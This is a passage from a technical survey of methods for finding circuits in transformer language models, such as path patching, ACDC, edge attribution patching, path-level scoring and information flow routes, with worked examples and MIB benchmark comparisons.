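A faithful circuit may still lack components that the model uses. To test for completeness, the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then compared how the two performed. Performance was similar when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some that left the logit differences of the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, a gap almost as large as the model's original score. These sets mixed heads from several groups, for example 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2,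 and the researchers could not say what the circuit was missing.

Minimality requires every head in the circuit to make a difference, at least once certain others are removed. All 26 heads passed this test. Removing the four S-inhibition heads left the circuit with a logit difference of 0.24. Some heads barely passed. With the name movers and negative heads already gone, removing the backup head 9.0 lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41, a drop of about 1% of the model's original score.

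A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative heads, was more faithful than the 26-head circuit, with a logit difference within 0.1 of the full model's. But it failed the completeness test more easily, even when the heads to remove were chosen at random, so comparing the two circuits on faithfulness alone would have favoured the less complete one.

The 87% figure depends on how the circuit is tested. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by replacing the outputs of whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead replaced edges at the token positions specified in the circuit, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did. Scores were lower when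 the replacement values came from individual counterfactual prompts than when they were averages.

The scores also varied widely between prompts. Even under the original test, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model on average partly because it overshoots on some prompts, which offsets falling short on others.

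### A hypothesis as a set of paths

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find connections one at a time. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) uses it to test a complete account of a behaviour. A hypothesis is a set of paths from input to output that are claimed to matter. The test gives those paths the original input and all other paths a counterfactual one. If the hypothesis is right, the output should not change.

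Paths share components, so one first has to separate them. For the network with two blocks, this means giving each occurrence of the input its own label:

x₂ = a + f₁(b) + f₂(c + f₁(d))

When a = b = c = d = x₀, this is the ordinary network. Each letter is the input to one path, and d is the input to the path through both blocks. To test the claim that this path is unimportant, we change d and keep the other three at x₀. The test also works when the blocks are nonlinear, because it doesn't split the output into a separate contribution for each path.

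Take the earlier example in which x₀ = 1, f₁(x) = x and f₂(u) = max(0, u − 1), and let the counterfactual input be 0. The network's output is 3. With d = 0, it is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, so the hypothesis leaves an effect of 1 unexplained. Changing all four inputs to 0 gives an output of 0, a total effect of 3. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues average both effects over many pairs of inputs and report

proportion explained = 1 − (average unexplained effect ÷ average total effect)

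which is 67% here. They usually take the absolute size of the effect on each input before averaging, so that an overshoot on one prompt cannot offset a shortfall on another.

#### Revising the account of induction heads

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this test to a two-layer, attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Their first hypothesis followed the simplest account of how induction heads work. In this account, the queries and values of the two induction heads receive tokens only by paths that skip the first layer, and their keys receive them only through the previous-token head. The hypothesis explained 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the model's predictions for ordinary web text, where 0% means doing no better than assuming the heads are irrelevant.

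The researchers then improved their hypothesis in three steps. Several heads in the first layer attend partly to their own position, which writes a transformed copy of the current token to the residual stream. Adding the paths through these heads raised the proportion explained to 48.6%. When the researchers tested the parts separately, the proportion rose from 48.7% to 72.6% for the queries and from 64.1% to 86.2% for the values. The identity of the token to be copied therefore reaches the induction heads through the first layer as well as by paths that skip it.

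Next, adding a short window of recent tokens let the induction heads match a sequence of tokens instead of a single one, and the figure rose to 55.2%.

To find what was still missing, the researchers looked in individual texts for words that the restricted model predicted less well. Many were names that had already appeared, such as "Newport" in an article about music festivals. One of the two induction heads also seems to raise the score of earlier tokens that tend to recur, whether or not the preceding words match. Adding the paths for this "parroting" brought the total to 73.5%, so the simple account described a real mechanism but left out much of what these two heads do.

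A high proportion explained shows that the chosen paths are sufficient, but the model may also use others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among identical components. If there are five, a hypothesis that includes any three explains everything, although the model uses all five.

### Dependence on prompts and replacement values

The evidence for the name circuit comes from 15 hand-written templates, and GPT-2 may not use a single mechanism even for these. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt. In GPT-2, the circuits fell into distinct clusters depending on the order of the names. The heads in different clusters received different signals, and a circuit averaged over both orders would hide these differences.

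The circuit is useful but incomplete outside the templates. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John gives something away. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. Repeating "John" a third time instead of "Mary" a second time caused no such errors, so the extra sentence alone did not cause them. But on the prompts that repeated both names, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis does not cover.

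As with the Colosseum and Louvre prompts, path patching misses anything a head does the same way on both inputs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues showed this with prompts like "The organization estimates that 50-", which GPT-2 small continues with a number 88.1% of the time. Adding random noise to the input of head 5.6 lowered this rate to 82.5%, while giving the head an input with a different number lowered it only to 88.0%. The head probably helps to recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number, which is true of both inputs in the second experiment.

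Similarly, the three-name prompts cannot show how GPT-2 predicts that a name should come next. Miller and colleagues suggest replacing values with zeros to include that step in the circuit, or with averages to treat it as given.

### Reducing the cost

Path patching needs many runs. Runs 1 and 2 can be reused for every sender, but runs 3 and 4 must be repeated for each one. Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small as senders to one set of receivers therefore takes up to 290 runs for each pair of prompts, or 58,000 for 200 pairs. Each head found this way then becomes a new receiver, which requires another search, and larger models have many more heads to test.

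Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, reduce the computation needed by discarding unpromising heads before the search. Their method, Accelerated Path Patching, borrows from pruning, which removes parts of a model so that it takes less computation to run. A quick calculation scores each head by the size of its weights and by how much its activations differ between the original and counterfactual prompts. This score can miss necessary heads that behave much the same on both prompts, such as some previous-token heads, so the method also keeps the heads that an ordinary pruning score selects. An automated version of path patching then searches only the remaining heads.

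Across five tasks and four models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, the first stage removed 56% of the heads on average. The complete method needed 60% to 93% less computation than path patching on the full model, but the resulting circuits were often somewhat worse. For the name task in GPT-2 small, ordinary path patching found 21 heads that restored 97.0% of the logit difference. The accelerated version found 19 heads, including 18 of those 21, and its circuit restored 82.5%. In GPT-2 large, the circuit shrank from 193 heads to 92, and the restored share fell from 92.6% to 68.3%.

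Even without the acceleration, the size of a circuit depends on the threshold for how large an effect a head must have to be included. On the same task in GPT-2 small, varying this threshold in automated path patching produced circuits ranging from 13 heads that restored 27% of the logit difference to 115 heads that restored 114%. Andersen and colleagues also searched only attention heads. They note that this is a poor fit for factual recall, which relies heavily on MLP blocks.

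## Scoring whole paths instead of single connections

Path patching needs several runs for every connection it tests, so most automatic methods for finding circuits score individual edges rather than whole paths. They then keep the edges that matter most.

### How automatic methods rank edges

Conmy and colleagues developed ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it replaces the value on each incoming edge in turn with the value from a counterfactual prompt. It then measures the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and the full model's, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. If the replacement raises the divergence by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC leaves the edge out for the rest of the search.

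One test used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

Each decision depends on the edges already removed, so the order of testing can affect the result. If either of two edges is enough for the answer, the search discards the one it tests first and keeps the other. Conmy and colleagues found that the order changed the outcome in one experiment. The replacement values also affect the result. On two tiny transformers built to run known programs, ACDC did poorly with counterfactual values but recovered the exact circuit with zeros.

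ACDC needs a run of the model for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates the effects of all edges from two forward runs and one backward pass for gradients:

change in the answer ≈ (counterfactual value − original value) · gradient

The formula crudely assumes that the gradient stays constant up to the counterfactual value. In a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, the estimates correlated only weakly with the effects of real patching (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large. Even so, ranking edges by these estimates recovered circuits found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. A ranking can be useful despite large errors if the important edges still end up near the top.

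Where the gradient is zero, the estimate is zero even if patching changes the output. Suppose a block computes max(0, u − 1), and its input is 0 on the original prompt and 4 on the counterfactual one. Patching raises its output from 0 to 3, but the slope at 0 is 0, so EAP predicts no change. The integrated-gradients variant, EAP-IG, averages the slope over several points between the two prompts. With five points, at 3.2, 2.4, 1.6, 0.8 and 0, the average slope is 0.6 and the estimate is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4.

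In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) found that three or more steps gave similarly faithful circuits on three tasks, and they used five. With five steps, the method takes five times as long as EAP. The circuits are faithful, but the method's scores still do not closely match those from real patching.

### Why an edge score is not a path score

A better estimate of an edge's effect does not solve another problem, which is that many paths can share one edge. Take a model with three blocks, each of which receives the input plus everything the earlier blocks have added. Let the input be x = 1, and let the blocks compute a(u) = 2u, b(u) = 3u and c(u) = u. Block a receives 1 and adds 2, block b receives 3 and adds 9, and block c receives 12 and adds 12. The output is 24. Because the blocks are linear, it is an exact sum over eight paths:

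| Blocks on the path | Contribution |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| a | 2 |
| b | 3 |
| c | 1 |
| a, b | 6 |
| a, c | 2 |
| b, c | 3 |
| a, b, c | 6 |

If we cut the edge from a to b by setting its value to zero, block b receives only 1 and adds 3. Block c then receives 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 and adds 6. The output falls from 24 to 12, so the edge gets a score of 12. Only 6 of that comes from the path input–a–b–output. The other 6 comes from the path that continues through c, and the edge score can't separate the two.

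Edge scores also count each path's contribution once for every edge on the path, so the scores of the model's ten edges add up to 70.

Two consecutive edges can both be important even if no information from the first passes along the second. Suppose a head *b* receives a name from *a* and a position from the input, and a later head *c* uses only the position from *b*. Cutting either edge would harm the answer, but no information from *a* reaches *c* through *b*.

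### Isolating Path Effects

Brunello and colleagues designed their method, Isolating Path Effects (IPE), to measure a single path from the input embeddings to the logits. It follows a change along the path and leaves everything else as it was in the normal run. If a node computes f and normally receives u, and the change arriving along the path is Δ, the node passes on

Δ′ = f(u + Δ) − f(u)

For the path input–a–b–output, the calculation is:

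1. Removing the input from the path gives Δ = −1.
2. Block a normally receives 1, so it passes on a(0) − a(1) = −2.
3. Block b normally receives 3, so it passes on b(1) − b(3) = −6.
4. Adding −6 to the final sum lowers the output from 24 to 18.

Block c still receives 12, because the change in b goes only to the output. The result is 6, the path's true contribution. Starting with the difference between the counterfactual and original inputs replaces the path's information instead of deleting it. Either way, only the nodes on the path have to run again.

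The recursion also works for nonlinear blocks, but the scores don't add up to the output. In the earlier network with f₁(x) = x and f₂(u) = max(0, u − 1), the four paths each score 1, for a total of 4, but the output is 3. The total is too high because removing either contribution to block 2 eliminates that block's whole output, so both paths through it get full credit. An IPE score is the effect of removing one path while all the others remain. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measure the same quantity when they change the input to only one path.

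#### Searching backwards

A model has far too many paths to score them all, so the search starts at the logits and extends paths towards the input. In the example, it would first score the partial path b–output. Removing everything that b adds to the final sum lowers the output by 9. If 9 is above the threshold, the search extends the path to each node that feeds b, which leads to input–b–output with a contribution of 3 and input–a–b–output with 6. Otherwise, it skips both paths.

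This saves work only if a partial path's score is an upper bound on the scores of its extensions, which Brunello and colleagues assume. The assumption holds in the example, where all contributions are positive, but it can fail when contributions cancel. Let the input again be 1, but let a(u) = −u and b(u) = 3u. Block b receives 1 − 1 = 0 and adds nothing, so b–output scores 0 and the search stops there. Yet input–b–output contributes 3, and input–a–b–output contributes −3. In trained transformers, some heads and MLP blocks partly cancel earlier ones, so the search can miss strong paths with opposing contributions.

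Searching forwards from the input would avoid recomputing the start of each path, but scoring an unfinished path would require running the whole model to include everything downstream. Brunello and colleagues tried a gradient estimate instead, but it performed poorly, especially in the early layers, where a forward search makes its first and most important decisions.

In the backward search, the number of paths rises exponentially as the threshold falls, and finding one new edge can require scoring a great many paths. The researchers consider the current implementation unsuitable for much larger models.

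#### Recovering the known circuit

On the name task in GPT-2 small, the paths IPE found covered 97.5% of the nodes in Wang and colleagues' circuit, leaving out the negative name movers, but only 47.6% of its edges. Brunello and colleagues attribute the gap to the number of possible edges, which grows with the square of the number of nodes.

Neither figure penalises extra components, so a search that returned the whole model would score 100% on both. The reference circuit's edges are also less certain than its nodes, because Wang and colleagues mostly patched groups of heads together. GPT-2 may hardly use some of the missing edges.

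### Scoring circuits on a common benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) created *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to compare methods without relying on a circuit found by hand. One of its two tracks ranks methods for finding circuits. It covers four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and its tasks include the name task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions.

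The benchmark replaces the values on all edges outside a circuit with counterfactual ones and calculates

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) ÷ (m(model) − m(empty))

where m is the logit difference and the empty circuit has counterfactual values everywhere. If the model scores 4, the empty circuit −4 and the circuit 2, faithfulness is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75.

Any method can reach 1 by including enough edges, so the benchmark tests circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and plots faithfulness against size. It summarises the curve in two ways:

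- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

Circuits that match the model at every size get a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. If faithfulness is 2 at every size, which would take a logit difference of 12 in the example above, CPR rises to 2 but CMD worsens to 1. CPR therefore rewards finding the components that help the right answer, while a good CMD also requires finding those that work against it, such as the negative name movers. A circuit that does nothing until it includes the whole model gets a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, because the benchmark draws a straight line between the results at 50% and 100%. Random edges get the same scores on GPT-2.

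Brunello and colleagues entered IPE in a 2025 competition based on this benchmark, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. In the table, which draws on both papers, CPR comes first and CMD second:

| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.28 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.73 |
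| Exact edge patching | 2.30 / 0.02 | 1.21 / 0.49 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| EAP | 1.20 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.07 |
| EAP-IG (between embeddings) | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.08 |
| IPE, deleting paths | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.47 / 0.53 |
| IPE, counterfactual paths | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.54 |

With counterfactuals, IPE nearly equals exact edge patching on GPT-2 and far outperforms information flow routes, a single-run method that scores 0.58 and 0.42. But no single series of circuits could have both a CPR of 2.24 and a CMD of 0.02, because if faithfulness averages 2.24 over all sizes, its average distance from 1 is at least 1.24. The two numbers must come from different selections of edges, most likely one by signed score and one by absolute size. The circuits with the high CPR strongly exaggerate the model's preference, while those with the low CMD match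 it.

The version that deletes paths does much worse on GPT-2, which Brunello and colleagues expected because the benchmark uses counterfactual values. It also scores paths differently, using the percentage change in the correct token's logit, while the other version averages two relative changes in probability. If replacing a path halves the probability of "Mary" from 0.8 to 0.4 and doubles that of "John" from 0.1 to 0.2, both changes count as 1, so the path's score is 1.

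On Qwen-2.5, a model with half a billion parameters, IPE does only slightly better than random. Brunello and colleagues suggest that IPE found too few edges for a model with many more layers. Because the search follows whole paths, it keeps scoring the same edges as parts of different paths and proposes few new ones. A lower threshold might help, but it would require much more computation.

They did not test this explanation, and it may not be complete. Exact edge patching scores every edge, so poor coverage cannot explain why its CMD on the Qwen name task was also bad, at 0.49. Mueller and colleagues suspect that they ran it on too few examples. They also point out that the effects of single edges may not predict the effect of removing many edges at once.

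The benchmark also discards most of the information that distinguishes a path method, because it accepts only scores for edges or nodes. Brunello and colleagues therefore gave each edge the sum of the scores of all the paths through it. In the three-block example, the edge from a to b would get 6 + 6 = 12, the same score as cutting the edge gives. In a linear model, the two scores would match for every edge if the search found all the paths. So IPE's results show how well it ranks edges, but not how well it identifies which edges belong to the same path.

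### Skill Path

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, first rewrite the model so that its paths have separate terms. For a layer with input x and attention output h, they write

MLP(x + h) = MLP(x) + MLP(h) + compensation

The compensation is whatever the other two terms leave out. In the two-block example, it is the 1 that the separate paths miss.

A layer of GPT-2 small is split into 29 terms: the unchanged stream, 12 heads, the MLP block applied to the stream, the MLP block applied to each of the 12 heads, two compensation terms and one term for biases. These add up exactly to the layer's output, but only because the compensation terms absorb every error. Paths run only through the other terms, so if two contributions have an effect only in combination, as in the two-block example, no path includes that effect.

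The researchers next use ACDC to prune the graph for many small groups of texts. A pruned graph for one skill may still contain paths for others. For the text "Generate a question with a", GPT-2 predicts "question" partly by induction, but also from the general context and what tends to follow "a". The researchers therefore also prune graphs for two altered versions of each text. One removes the skill but keeps the background, and the other isolates what the last token predicts by itself. A path's score is the share of samples in which it appears in the original text's graph but in neither of the other two.

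This tests complete chains against counterfactual texts, but the score measures how often a path survives pruning, not how much it changes the answer.

To check whether the paths matter, the researchers removed them and counted how often the model still gave its original answer. They examined three skills: using the previous token, induction, and in-context learning from worked examples, which they tested on four datasets. After they removed the paths for any one of these skills, the model gave its original answer 0% to 8% of the time. After they removed 500 random paths, roughly as many as in a typical skill, it did so 18% to 30% of the time. Much of the damage therefore comes from removing hundreds of paths, regardless of which ones. Removing the in-context learning paths also destroyed performance on the previous-token texts. This would happen if complex skills contain the simple ones,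 but also if the removals harm the model in general.

It is also unclear which procedure produced the removal figures. An earlier version, *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024), describes a different pruning procedure that uses zeros as replacement values, but its table of accuracies is identical.

#### Simple skills in early layers

Chen, Yang and colleagues report which layers contain the nodes that receive more than ten skill paths. These nodes are in layers 0 to 2 for the previous-token skill, layers 0 to 6 for induction, and nearly all layers for in-context learning. This order fits the two-step account of induction heads.

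The paper's own list of nodes fits this pattern less neatly, since it includes two nodes in layer 11, the last layer, for both simpler skills. The plots of how the nodes are distributed cover only layers 1 to 10. The pattern was clear with ACDC and two other pruning methods, but less distinct with edge pruning and EAP. The experiments all used GPT-2 small, and they support a tendency for simpler skills to involve earlier layers in that model, with exceptions in the last layer.

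The researchers also argue that complex skills contain simpler ones. With ACDC as the pruning method, 74% of the edges in the induction paths also appear in the previous-token paths, compared with 19% for ordinary ACDC circuits. As a control, they used the "1517 to 15" task, which should need the previous-token skill but not induction. It shared 68% of its edges with the previous-token skill and 13% with induction.

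However, showing that induction contains the previous-token skill requires the reverse ratio, the share of previous-token edges that also appear in induction. Five of the 14 main previous-token nodes are also on the induction list. The two skills clearly overlap, but the evidence that one contains the other is weaker.

### The best methods since the 2025 competition

Mueller and colleagues originally found that EAP-IG between embeddings was the best method on average. Three teams then entered eight methods in the 2025 competition. A hybrid method from *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had the highest CPR scores. It averages the edge scores of EAP, two versions of EAP-IG and a slower method that learns which edges to keep. On the three combinations in the table above, its average CPR was 1.83, compared with 1.59 for EAP-IG, and both had an average CMD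 of 0.03.

An entry by Nikankin and colleagues did especially well on CMD, partly by discarding edges whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. Its CMD on the name task was 0.02 for GPT-2 and 0.01 for Qwen-2.5, but 0.45 for Llama 3.1 on multiple-choice questions. Arad and colleagues concluded that the best method depended on the metric. They did not compare running times.

Several newer methods have matched or passed the original baselines. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) presents RelP, which computes gradients through a simplified replacement for the model. Compared with the methods in the benchmark's original paper, RelP had the best CMD on three of five Llama 3.1 tasks and the second best on the other two. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports scores comparable to those of EAP and EAP-IG.

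The most recent comparison, *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, October 2026), concerns sets of components. It starts from the backup heads in GPT-2's name circuit. When the researchers replaced the name movers' outputs, the backups compensated, so the name movers scored only 0.14 and the backups 0.74. When they also held a varying selection of later components at their normal values, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

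Their method, JuntaLearner, applies this idea on a larger scale. It repeatedly draws a set of components, replaces all their outputs at once, fixes some of the later ones and measures the damage. It then raises the chance of drawing components from the more damaging sets, and the sets shrink as training proceeds.

On the benchmark's public test data, a single run without tuning had a better CMD than the circuits released with *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method that learns which components to keep. It also did better on two new measures of how much removing the circuit harms the task and how much more it harms that task than other tasks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues do not claim a lead on CPR, which they criticise for rewarding overshoot. They also object that both benchmark metrics give as much weight to circuits with 50% to 51% of the components as to those with 1% to 2%. The smallest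 circuits, which are the easiest to study, therefore hardly affect the score.

A good average over a task may also hide poor results on individual prompts. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) looked for circuits for single exam questions in a one-billion-parameter Llama model. On astronomy questions, EAP-IG's circuits needed about 100,000 of the 386,713 edges to do better than random ones. The usual faithfulness score was also unstable, because it divides by the difference between the model's scores on the original and altered questions, which can be tiny. In one case, the model scored −0.04 on the question and −0.16 on the altered version, so a circuit that scored 0.10 had a faithfulness of more than 2.

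Wu and Barez blame noisy gradients and the practice of scoring edges separately. They got better results by also finding circuits for paraphrases of the question and keeping the circuit that worked best on the original. With this method, circuits with 1.3% of the edges recovered about 60% of the model's performance on an average question, by a measure that penalises overshoot.

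## Reading routes from a single run of the model

The methods for ranking edges and paths all measure or estimate the effect of changing some value in the model. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) instead run the model once without changing anything, save its internal values and look at how much each contribution adds to the residual stream.

### A graph of token representations

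In their graph, a node is not a component but the residual stream at one token position, either after an attention block or after a whole layer. The edges are the things that add up to the next node:

- A residual edge carries the existing stream past a block unchanged.
- An MLP edge carries the MLP block's output at the same position.
- An attention edge carries what the heads fetch from one position.

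Each edge crosses only one block, so a contribution that skips five layers appears as a chain of residual edges.

Ferrando and Voita score attention edges by splitting the attention block's output by head and by source position. At the 14th token of a prompt, the 12 heads of GPT-2 small give 12 × 14 = 168 terms, plus the stream itself. As in the attention-only model, this split requires fixed attention weights, so the scores don't measure what made a head attend where it did. For example, the S-inhibition heads in the name circuit work by changing the name movers' queries, but a route can include them only because they add a lot to the stream at the final "to".

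### How the importance of an edge is calculated

Suppose a node y is the sum of the contributions z₁, z₂ and so on. The score of one contribution is

proximity(zⱼ, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖zⱼ − y‖₁, 0)

importance(zⱼ, y) = proximity(zⱼ, y) ÷ total proximity of all contributions

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. The closer a contribution is to the sum, the more important it counts as.

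Suppose the stream is (4, 1) and the MLP block adds (1, 1). The new stream is (5, 2), whose size is 5 + 2 = 7. The old stream's distance from the new one is 1 + 1 = 2, so its proximity is 7 − 2 = 5. The MLP output's distance is 4 + 1 = 5, so its proximity is 7 − 5 = 2. The residual edge therefore has an importance of 5/7, or 71%, and the MLP edge has 2/7, or 29%.

When nothing cancels, as here, the proximity is the size of the contribution. If instead the stream is (4, 3) and the MLP block adds (0, −3), the two partly cancel and the new stream is (4, 0). The proximities are then 4 − 3 = 1 for the old stream and max(4 − 7, 0) = 0 for the MLP output, so the MLP edge gets an importance of zero even though the block has erased one of the stream's two entries.

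Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) introduced the measure in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* and used it to find which input words matter to text classifiers. Earlier work had used the length of each contribution, which ignores its direction. Ordinary length is also calculated by squaring every entry, so a few dimensions with unusually large values can dominate it. Adding the entries' absolute values instead reduces that problem.

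### Searching from the prediction downwards

The search has three steps:

1. Start at the top of the residual stream, at the position whose next token is of interest.
2. Score every edge into this node and keep those with an importance above a threshold, τ.
3. Do the same for each node that the kept edges come from, down to the embeddings.

Suppose the stream is (48, 50) and the MLP block adds (1, 1). The MLP edge then has an importance of 2%. With a threshold of τ = 0.04, the search keeps only the residual edge, so the route skips the MLP block. With τ = 0.01, the route also goes through the block. The block runs and adds its output to the stream in both cases, so τ only changes whether the route includes it.

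The threshold applies to each edge separately, so a chain of ten edges with an importance of 0.05 each is kept at τ = 0.04, although the product of the ten scores is about 10⁻¹³. Ferrando and Voita also drop the terms of single heads that fall below τ before they add up the heads. If twelve heads each contribute 3% from the same token, all twelve terms are dropped at τ = 0.04, even though together they contribute 36%. In their experiments, the researchers noticed no significant difference from dropping terms before the sum.

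Residual edges tend to be strong. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) reports that in models trained to fill in hidden words, attention blocks preserve a token's own vector more than they mix in its context.

Ferrando and Voita found an extreme case in Llama 2 7B, a model Meta released in 2023. At the first full stop in a text, nearly all heads and MLP blocks outside the first and last few layers had an importance close to zero. Even at τ = 0.01, the route there ran mostly along residual edges. Later tokens attended to this full stop much as they attend to the special token at the start of the text. This happened even when the full stop did not end a sentence, as in "St. Thomas". However, the importance scores are relative, so if an early layer writes a very large vector to the residual stream, everything that later layers add will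 have a small share, whatever its effect.

### Agreement with circuits found by patching

On the name task in GPT-2 small, Ferrando and Voita counted how often each head appeared in the routes. Most of the frequent heads belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by patching. Several other heads appeared in almost every route, but they also appeared for the contrasting prompts with three different names, so subtracting one set of frequencies from the other removed them. These heads seem to perform general functions that any such sentence requires.

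The subtraction also removed the previous-token heads, which are part of the circuit found by patching. Ferrando and Voita conclude that these heads are not specific to the task. But a head can be equally active on two prompts and carry different information on each, which patching detects but comparing how often the head is active does not.

The same distinction matters for their second test, on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The researchers who first found a circuit for this task used contrasting prompts in which the first year ended in 01. Ferrando and Voita found that the important heads mattered just as much on those prompts, since the model must still predict a number above 01. When the year ended in 00, the heads associated with the comparison became less important. They take this as a sign that patching is fragile, because its results depend on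 the choice of contrasting prompts.

The choice of contrast matters, as Miller and colleagues found for the name circuit. This experiment is only indirect evidence of that, because the importance scores come from Ferrando and Voita's own method. Replacing 32 with 01 can reveal which heads carry the number, even if the same heads are active in both cases.

The strongest arguments for the method are practical. It needs only one run of the model, works on any prompt, and requires no template or matched counterfactual. On 50 examples of the name task, it took 5 seconds, while ACDC took 8 minutes. Because the method doesn't disable any part of the model, it doesn't trigger backup heads, which would distort the result.

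### Heads that matter for most text, and heads that specialise

Ferrando and Voita's method doesn't need templates, so they could study ordinary text. They scored every head and MLP block of Llama 2 7B on 1,000 sentences from a large collection of web pages.

Heads that fetch information from the previous token were nearly always by far the most important in their layers. A head counted as one of these if it drew more than half of its influence from the previous token in at least 70% of cases. In the lower layers, another important group of heads joined the pieces of split words. These heads were active on the later pieces of a word and almost inactive on the first.

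The researchers then compared web text with computer code, simple arithmetic and text in English, Russian, Italian and Spanish. Some heads that mattered little for web text became highly important for code, addition or non-English text, and the heads were different in each case. Addition and subtraction mostly used the same heads, but each had a few of its own. No heads were specific to a single language. The last MLP block mattered much less for non-English text than for the other inputs.

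To check the importance scores, Ferrando and Voita examined which tokens the weights of some specialised heads promote. One code head promotes forms of "return", and another promotes "iOS", "Java" and "Android". Heads for other languages promote tokens from several languages, but one of them also promotes "Sydney" and "Queensland". The weights broadly agree with the importance scores, but an ablation would still be needed to show that the model gets worse at code without the code heads.

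*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) turned the method into an interactive program. It draws the routes for a chosen prediction and lets the user vary the threshold. Clicking on an edge shows which heads are responsible for it, and clicking on an MLP block shows the neurons that contributed most. The user can also apply the logit lens at any node. The developers tested the program on models with up to 30 billion parameters and recommend it for forming and checking hypotheses, for example about whether a model calculates a sum or has memorised it.

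### Why a large contribution may have no effect

The importance score measures a contribution's share of the stream, not its effect on later blocks. A later head uses only a few of the stream's dimensions, so a large vector outside them scores highly without affecting that head. A small vector within those dimensions may determine where the head attends, despite its low score.

Models with Attention Residuals give explicit weights to earlier outputs, which lets researchers test how far shares and effects can diverge. In *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, Javadov (2026) studied such a model with 600 million parameters. The model had to look up a value in a short list and choose it from four options. Javadov removed one source at a time, rescaled the remaining weights and measured the drop in the log-probability of the right answer.

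For the MLP blocks, the most recent outputs had 60% of the weight, and removing them worsened performance by 1.25. The embedding had only 23%, but removing it worsened performance by 6.38. The last completed group of layers had about 9%, and removing it worsened performance by just 0.06. Averaging may explain part of the mismatch between weight and effect, since the weights are averages over all layers and the embedding's effect arose almost entirely in the first third. Other sources may also have compensated for the missing group. These weights differ from Ferrando and Voita's scores, but reading them as effects carries the same risk.

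#### Results on the benchmark

On the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, the method's CPR of 0.58 and CMD of 0.42 for the name task in GPT-2 small put it above random edges (0.25 and 0.75) but far behind exact edge patching (2.30 and 0.02). Its results on other models and tasks varied widely (CPR first, CMD second):

| Model and task | Information flow routes | Random edges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, names | 0.31 / 0.69 | 0.28 / 0.72 |
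| Gemma 2, names | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.30 / 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1, names | 0.09 / 0.83 | 0.25 / 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1, arithmetic | 0.89 / 0.22 | 0.25 / 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1, multiple choice | 0.52 / 0.48 | 0.26 / 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1, harder science questions | 0.24 / 0.76 | 0.25 / 0.74 |

In all, it beat random edges on 8 of 11 combinations of model and task.

Part of the gap comes from a difference in aims. The benchmark uses counterfactual values, so general components that do the same thing on both prompts do not count in it. The method's scores are also never negative, so they cannot separate name movers from negative name movers. Mueller and colleagues also had to adapt the method to a graph of components, so they did not test exactly the graph that Ferrando and Voita use.

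The method did better on a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit for the name task. They measured how often an edge in the circuit ranked above one outside it. Information flow routes scored 0.71, compared with 0.81 for the best method, 0.44 for random edges and 0.28 for exact edge patching.

#### Routes that pass through generated words

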